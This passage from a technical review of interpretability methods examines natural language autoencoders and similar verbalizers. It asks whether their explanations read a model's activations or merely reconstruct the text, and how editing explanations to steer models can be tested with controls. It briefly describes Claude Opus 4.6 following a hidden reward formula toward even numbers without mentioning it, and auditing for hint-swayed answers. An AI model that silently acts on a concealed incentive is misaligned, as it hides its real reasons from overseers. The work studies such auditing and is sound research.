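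With activations from every token, this two-step procedure averaged 0.64 over the six categories, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer. It was again somewhat worse on the questions about athletes and better on those about food. With a single activation, the rebuilt texts were much less accurate, and the procedure averaged about 0.3 with the better of two inversion models, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes averaged only 0.10 when it was limited to one try per question, using the same layer as the inversion model.

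A poor reconstruction of the text can be good enough to answer a question, because most questions depend on a single detail. If the rebuilt passage is garbled but still mentions the United States, any language model can answer "dollar".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that NLAs might learn to repeat the input text, since this would help the reconstructor, and they found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from it. An NLA can't reproduce everything, because its explanations are limited to under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer, but it could still recover the most useful parts. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably score well on all five of the tests they used to track NLAs during training. They therefore use the tests to compare NLAs with each other, not to show that NLAs reveal something the text doesn't.

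### When the two models know different things

In both of these experiments, the verbalizer and the target knew the same facts, so it made no difference whose knowledge an answer came from. Li and colleagues then separated the two. They invented people and gave each a country, a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but not the verbalizer. Here are the accuracies for naming a person's country:

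| Facts the target learned | Ordinary model without this training | LatentQA verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| The same countries, shuffled among the people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Made-up people and made-up countries | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the countries undermines the 0.72 result. If the verbalizer had taken its answers from the target's activations, shuffling should have made little difference, because the target had learned the shuffled facts too. Instead, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. Given a Polish-sounding name, for example, it would tend to answer "Poland" even if the target had learned "Brazil".

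The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, because the verbalizer could score only by spelling out a made-up word it had never seen. The activations also came from the first half of the network, where the target may not yet have retrieved the fact.

The most telling experiment reversed the arrangement, with a verbalizer that had learned facts about the made-up people and a target that had not. Accurate reports on this target would contain none of those facts and so score about zero. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When the target had learned the facts as well, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since an enlarged version of the dataset had at most ten possible values per attribute. Even so, the verbalizers scored about the same whether or not the target had learned the facts.

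NLAs and NLTs aren't asked questions that invite such answers. But an NLT has learned to name strengthened and suppressed tokens in every explanation, which can lead it to fill them in for much the same reason.

### Explanations that beat the text

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where NLA explanations were more useful to a reader than the text itself, which should not happen if an NLA only recovered the text and commented on it. They chose three attributes that help predict the next word but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to report: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. After removing documents that gave the answer away, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify each attribute, either from the text or from NLA explanations of Qwen's own activations at four to eight random positions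 in the text. They worded the request in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of text inversion. If the verbalizer just rebuilt the text and judged it the way ordinary Qwen does, it could hardly do better than Qwen given the original text. Qwen's activations seem to contain information about the writer that Qwen doesn't use when asked directly.

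The gain could have other causes, though. The NLA's warm start used explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, so the verbalizer may have learned from Claude which features of a text indicate its period. It could then recover some of the wording and draw a better conclusion than an untrained Qwen. Qwen also received eight explanations for each position, or 32 to 64 per document, and many noisy descriptions can together be more reliable than one reading. A fairer comparison would train a copy of Qwen on the same Claude explanations, give it the text instead of the activation, and have it write the same number of descriptions.

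The advantage also depends on which model guesses from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA can add less. An auditor with access to a strong model might learn little about a book's period from the NLA's explanations, even if those explanations accurately report what Qwen represents.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than the other models did, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which suggests that general knowledge isn't all that matters. But models more similar to Llama-3.1-8B also described its features better than less similar ones did, so the advantage may come from a compatible internal format rather than any special access a model has to itself.

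### Whether a hint changed the answer

A book's period is a fact about the text, even if Qwen has trouble naming it. Bazzani and Mossing ran a harder test, asking whether an NLA could reveal why Qwen3-8B had given a wrong answer. They showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last one it marked a wrong option. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked option because of the square, and sometimes it would have made the same mistake anyway. The researchers told these cases apart by removing the misleading square and asking again.

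They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge model read the NLA's explanation at the last square, along with 48 labeled examples, and estimated the probability that the hint had influenced Qwen. In both kinds of case, the text contains a misleading square and Qwen answers wrongly. Recovering the text therefore helps little, because the correct verdict depends on what Qwen would have done without the square.

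Scores on this test stayed flat after the first 100 training updates. They also hardly changed when the NLA received more layers, information from earlier positions, or a reward for true claims, although most of the other scores improved substantially. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different situation, in which case better training couldn't help.

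In at least one setting, the explanations did contain the information. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model opinion survey questions, first plainly and then with some pressure, such as a claim that most people chose option C. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the suggested option. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA explanations and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation).

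The explanations predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81. They predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of only 0.58–0.60, no better than the answer alone. When the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations themselves, reached 0.86. The verbalizer's input therefore contained the relevant information, but its explanations did not include it. When the pressure was a stated personal preference, the probe's lead was much smaller, at 0.68 against 0.60.

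On Sood's second dataset, the explanations scored much higher (0.83–0.92). That dataset had only 32 distinct claims, compared with 200 survey questions in the first, and Sood thinks the scores were higher simply because it was easier for the classifier.

The training reward may explain the omission. When Sood added a sentence to the explanations correctly stating whether the model had been swayed, the reconstructor rebuilt the activations no better than when the sentence stated the opposite. Training therefore doesn't reward an NLA for getting this right.

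Sood's experiments also give a reason to be careful with flat scores like Bazzani and Mossing's, because a judge that finds nothing in an explanation may have missed something. Sood planted an unusual word in every explanation of a swayed answer and in none of the others, then had a language model pick the swayed one from each pair. The judge could have scored 100% by noticing the word, but it got 43% right for one NLA and 70.5% for the other. Bazzani and Mossing's labeled examples probably helped their judge, and planting a known signal would show how much.

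### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the largest test of this kind, using unexpected behavior that models showed on mostly real user prompts. In one case, asked to explain a script, Gemma-3-27B wrote that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The function's misleading parameter names, "max" and "min", evidently caused the error. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

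An automated investigator ran thousands of such experiments. For each proposed edit, Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether the edit would change the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. In the baseline condition, Claude saw only the transcript. In the others, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE to examine Gemma's activations, with up to five queries per prediction. One NLA query could cover 32 token positions.

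| What the predictor could use | AUROC on 1,294 edits |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study and with GPT-5.5 making the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

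The NLA made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behavior. Weaker clues of a link appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. These clues had some predictive value, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated what Claude could already infer from the text.

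A well-informed explanation can still mislead. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations described listing famous streamers. This was plausible because xqc is one, and Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. The idea of famous streamers may have come from Gemma's activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but either way it didn't cause Gemma to choose xqc.

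Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether two older Claude models could guess the discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with NLAs. One discovery was why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The cause was training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Given only a description of the behavior, the two older models included this cause among their first three guesses in 10 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. For each of the three other discoveries, both models included the right answer among their first three guesses in at least 8 of 10 attempts. A correct guess doesn't establish the cause, and whoever wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Still, an NLA's plausible hypothesis is less impressive if a model without access to the activations would have produced it too.

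The negative result is limited because the predictor was a strong model that had the whole transcript, so an explanation could be true of Gemma and still not improve the predictor's predictions. Most of the behaviors were also fairly simple. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools helped uncover secrets that researchers had trained into a model, because a secret word stands out in an explanation when it appears nowhere in the text. The causes in this study, by contrast, were ordinary parts of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence for now.

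### What this means for output shifts

Hao's verbalizer receives the shift without the text, so it can't read the text directly, but it can still recover part of it from the shift. As noted earlier, a few clues are enough for a good guess. The warm start trains the verbalizer to recover such clues, because the teacher sees the text when writing its explanations, and the verbalizer has to learn to infer facts about the text from the shift to imitate them.

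Because the verbalizer is also a further-trained copy of the target model, the two would make closely matching predictions from the same text. If the verbalizer recovered the entire text, it could therefore name the right token nearly every time without detecting the target's prediction in the shift. This would be harmless to someone who only wants to know the next token, but the rest of the explanation, such as which ambiguity the layers resolved, would be a guess based on the text.

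Some parts of an NLT's explanation probably deserve more trust than others. In Sood's experiments, NLA explanations were very good at revealing which answer a model was about to give, which is close to what an NLT does when it names the likely next token. But an explanation such as "strengthened 'of' because it recognized a set phrase" implies that the model would have favored "of" less without the phrase. NLAs did poorly on claims like this, and nobody has tested NLTs on them.

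### Controls for a shift verbalizer

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several popular methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. It recommends testing each method on a system where there is nothing to find.

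Five controls would serve this purpose for an NLT. Hao's post reports none of them for the accuracy of the explanations.

| Control | What changes | What a good result would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only guesser | Another model writes the bullets from the text, without the shift | The text alone accounts for the NLT's accuracy |
| Shuffled vectors | The verbalizer gets the shift from a different position | The explanations are right because they would fit almost anywhere |
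| Random vectors | The verbalizer gets a meaningless vector of normal length | The tokens it names are the ones it always names |
| Warm start only | The audit uses the verbalizer from before RL | All the accuracy comes from imitating the teacher |
| Altered target | The target has learned unusual continuations, but the verbalizer hasn't | The verbalizer completes the text from its own knowledge |

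The text-only guesser should be a different model given the full text, or a copy of the target given only the last few words. A copy given the full text would reproduce the target's predictions exactly, so no verbalizer could be more accurate at naming likely tokens. Varying the number of words given to the copy would show how many it needs to match the accuracy of an NLT's explanation. If the explanation is about as accurate as a guess from the last two words, the shift has contributed little beyond those words.

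The vectors should be shuffled only between positions with the same current word, as with the chance baseline suggested earlier. Suppose 48% of the token claims are right with the true shift and 40% are right with a shift from another position where the current word is "ranks". Then only 8 percentage points depend on more than the word itself.

Given random vectors, the verbalizer will almost certainly still write fluent bullets, because it has learned to do nothing else. Those bullets show what it tends to write regardless of its input. If it names "of" as often for random vectors as for real ones, then "of" in a real explanation is very weak evidence. A related control is to train a second NLT on a target model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations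 of an untrained network. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words in the review. Likewise, if an NLT could name a text's topic from a random network's shifts, it would have to be getting the topic from the words.

The warm-start control would need only a second audit, which could show no gain from RL. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues further trained NLA verbalizers to answer questions, the verbalizer that had only the warm start sometimes did better than those also trained with RL.

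A verbalizer that recovers the text and completes it could pass most of these controls. Its explanations would get worse with shuffled or random vectors, because it would recover the wrong text or none, and they might well improve during RL. The altered-target control would expose it. One could briefly train a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct until it predicts "above" instead of "of" after "the ranks", then give the copy's shifts to the original verbalizer. If the explanation mentions "above", the verbalizer has detected the target's changed prediction, but if it mentions "of", the verbalizer has completed the phrase from its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues' verbalizers did with the shuffled countries.

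The new continuations should be ordinary words, so that a failure can't be due to unfamiliar vocabulary. The training should also be light enough that the verbalizer still does as well as before on unrelated texts. Otherwise, it may fail only because the shifts have become unfamiliar. Passing would show that an NLT can get the token from the shift, but checking the reason it gives would still require intervening on the model.

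## Testing explanations by editing them and changing the model

Researchers can easily intervene on a model with the reconstructor, because it can turn any text into a vector, including edited text. Suppose an explanation says that the model plans to end a line of verse with "rabbit". A researcher changes the word to "mouse", uses the reconstructor to turn each version into a vector, and adds the difference to the model's activation as it runs, a technique called steering. If the explanation was right about the plan, the line should now end differently.

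With z for the original explanation, z′ for the edited one and R for the reconstructor, the direction of the edit is

d = R(z′) − R(z)

and the activation h at the chosen layer and token becomes

h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

The researcher chooses the strength α. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

A simpler method is to replace h with the vector rebuilt from the edited text, but this also puts all of the reconstructor's errors into the model. Using the difference between the two rebuilt vectors cancels any errors they share. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing h on Claude Opus 4.6, the model's behavior didn't change. Replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had found the model's plans for rhymes.

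*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle without using activations. It contradicts the content of a written explanation and measures how far the model's prediction shifts, on the grounds that contradicting a faithful explanation should change the prediction.

### A rhyme and a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's original second line ended in "a starving rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then steered the model only at the line break.

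At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The researchers reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some completions were broken, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or have been rebuilt imperfectly.

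"Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit didn't replace one rhyme with another. The researchers acknowledge that it may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show that steering can work in this superficial way. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". When they reassigned the letters so that A stood for "expected", a vector meant to favor "expected" still pushed the model toward C. On another dataset, though, the vectors' effects depended more on the meaning than on the letter.

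The second experiment on Opus 4.6 avoids this problem. A formula in the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The researchers took five NLA explanations at the formula's closing bracket, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the average of the resulting vectors at that token. Over ten repetitions with new explanations, this produced odd answers more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit named no particular number, so it can't have worked just by making a word it contained more likely.

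However, whether Opus gave an even number depended on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and the researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model. Opus also gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that merely blurred the information about the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. Starting from a formula that penalizes even numbers would distinguish the two. Changing "penalty" to "reward" should then produce even numbers, while blurring the formula should leave the answers odd.

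### Wrong answers that many vectors can repair

Hu and Greenblatt tried editing explanations on the mathematics problems that Gemma had answered without written reasoning. For the problem where Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, they changed the explanation's topic from Carmichael numbers to powers of two with composite neighbors. When they steered Gemma with the difference between the two versions, it answered 6. On its own, this result looks like strong evidence that the explanation had identified the mistake.

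Hu and Greenblatt then collected 65 wrong answers that looked as if editing the explanation might correct them. Steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 of the 65, and steering with the edit from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. The steering vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they didn't share one component that removes mistakes. They conclude that disturbing the activation is often enough to make Gemma answer correctly. This would make sense if the right answer was already a close second, because anything that weakened the first choice could then put the right answer on top.

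With only 65 cases, the 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates runs from about 11 percentage points in favor of the unrelated edits to 14 in favor of the matching ones. An edit's content may therefore help somewhat, but a single repaired answer is very weak evidence that the content made the difference.

### Fairer comparisons

The reward experiment compared an edit with a random vector of the same length, which is a fairly easy test to pass. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction of interest. With Hao's 896 dimensions, the typical cosine would be about 0.03. Two vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by very different amounts.

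Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjusted each vector's strength until all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same KL divergence. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users, and compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

| Comparison vectors | Typical size of cosine with the tested vector | Number with a larger effect |
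|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in the activations | 0.34 | 0 |
| Built from the same examples, with positive and negative swapped at random | 0.58 | 4 |

The tested vector beat the first two kinds of comparison vector but missed the study's preset threshold against the third. All four vectors that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it, so they were partly copies of it, which makes the third comparison harder to interpret. Reversing the tested vector changed its effect from +4.2 to −3.9, which would be unlikely if the vector were merely disturbing the model.

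Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used opposite edits to similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B reasons in writing before it answers, and often interrupts itself with a paragraph that starts with "Wait". In 200 of these texts, Vitenko chose one paragraph break before an ordinary paragraph and one before "Wait". A "doubt" edit changed the NLA's prediction of what comes next to a sentence about double-checking, and a "continue" edit changed it to the next step of the solution. The table gives the share of cases in which the next paragraph opened with doubt:

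| Position of the break | No vector | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |

The doubt edit added doubt where there was little, and the continue edit removed it where there was a lot. A general disturbance could explain one of these results but is unlikely to explain both. Vitenko kept the strength at 0.25 because even the control edits suppressed doubt at higher strengths, much as unrelated vectors repaired Gemma's answers.

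The doubt edit contained the word "Wait", so part of its effect may have been to make that word more likely. Edits with opposite meanings also don't always produce opposite vectors. When Vitenko averaged each edit's vectors over 35 positions, the two averages were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.02). Steering whole solutions with the doubt average didn't clearly add doubt, but steering with the negative of the continue average nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs.

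### Whether a successful edit confirms the explanation

A successful edit shows that the rebuilt direction affects the output, but not that the original explanation was true. Suppose the NLA had wrongly written that Opus planned to end the line with "hedgehog". Changing "hedgehog" to "mouse" would still give a vector that favors "mouse", and the line might well end in "mouse". Vitenko notes that the NLA's explanations may not be necessary, because hand-written texts passed through the reconstructor might give a similar direction. The edits in that study worked even though the NLA had an FVE of only 0.30 on reasoning text.

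Šekrst and Geld make a related objection to the reward experiment. The difference vector may carry the content of the edit, so that Opus responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The result would then show that the edited state is connected to the choice of number, but not whether that state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain answers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for steering in general. Even if a vector controls a behavior, it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses that vector to represent the corresponding concept.

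This objection seems right, but a different edit could test the original claim more directly. Replacing "rabbit" with "an animal" removes the alleged plan without supplying a new word. If Opus did plan "rabbit", that ending should become less common, and the drop should be larger than after a similar edit to a word that was never part of the plan. Šekrst and Geld recommend editing single clauses as a check that takes little effort. If changing a clause doesn't change the rebuilt vector, the reconstruction score doesn't support that clause, and they would label it unverified.

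Steering can also produce effects that the model never produces by itself. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing an MLP's output along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%. Replacing the entire output changed the preference by only 8%. The change along one direction had activated a normally dormant pathway. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers disagree about how common this is in practice.

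One precaution is to steer with vectors no larger than the activation differences that occur naturally between prompts, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does in one of its comparisons. For the rhyme, one could measure how much the activation at the line break differs between couplets that end in "rabbit" and couplets that end in "mouse". Steering at a strength of 0.5 may change the activation by much more than that.

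Editing an explanation mostly tests the reconstructor, since the reconstructor supplies the vector. To test the verbalizer, Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 known concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 and checked whether the NLA named the concepts. The standard NLA did so more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. A verbalizer can't get an added concept from the original text, so naming the concept is good evidence that it read the activation.

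### An editing test for output shifts

Hao reports no editing test for the NLT. The simplest one would change "Strengthened 'of'" to "Strengthened 'in'" in an explanation at "the ranks". One would then rebuild a shift from each version, add the difference d between the two shifts to h₂₄, and apply the final normalization and output matrix. If the reconstructor produces shifts at their original length, there is no need to choose a strength for d.

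The edit predicts that "in" will gain on "of". The natural measure is the change in the gap between their logits:

G = (logit of "in" − logit of "of") with d − (logit of "in" − logit of "of") without d

In the four-token example, "of" ends at 7 and "in" at 3, so the gap is −4. If the edit swapped these values, the gap would be +4 and G would be 8. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a similar contrast between a target and a control. It requires that the control's own direction reverse the effect and that random directions not produce it.

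For Hao's whole-network shift, though, this test is almost impossible to fail. No layers remain after h₂₄, and later positions don't read the last layer's output. Suppose the reconstructor has merely learned to add some multiple c of a token's row in the output matrix whenever an explanation says that the token was strengthened. Writing u for a row and leaving normalization aside, d is c(u_in − u_of), and

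G = (u_in − u_of) · d = c‖u_in − u_of‖²

This is positive for any two different rows if c is positive, even if the NLT's claim that the model strengthened "of" is false. The test would therefore check how the reconstructor uses the words, not the model's computation, though that could still be useful. If changing "strengthened" to "suppressed" hardly affects the rebuilt shift, the reconstructor is using only the names of the tokens.

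Testing the model requires a shift that ends before the final layer. One could train an NLT on the shift from the embedding to layer 18, add d to h₁₈ and let the last six layers run. Applying the logit lens to h₁₈ with and without d gives a predicted G, and the model's final logits give the actual G. If the predicted G is 6, an actual G of 5 means the later layers mostly kept the change, while 0.5 means they mostly undid or ignored it.

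Each edit should have controls, with the strengths adjusted so that all the vectors disturb unrelated predictions equally:

| Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Reword the explanation but keep "of" | The gap hardly changes |
| Make the same edit to an explanation from another position | The gap changes less than with the position's own explanation |
| Replace "of" with "some word" | "Of" falls where the layers really promoted it, and falls less where they didn't |
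| Use u_in − u_of directly, without any text | The gap changes less than with the edited explanation |

Hu and Greenblatt used 65 positions, which gives the difference between their success rates a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 500 positions and similar success rates, the margin would be about 5 points.

Editing the stated reason is harder, because the edit has to imply a prediction beyond the named token. Suppose the explanation says that the model strengthened "of" because it recognized a set phrase, and a researcher changes the reason to "because the last word is a plural noun". The researcher can work out what to expect from the model's real predictions after ordinary plurals, such as "the roofs" and "the members". The probability of "of" should fall somewhat and the probabilities of words like "and" and "were" should rise, by roughly the difference between those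 predictions and the one after "the ranks". If the vector rebuilt from the new reason is the same as before, the test provides no evidence about the reason.
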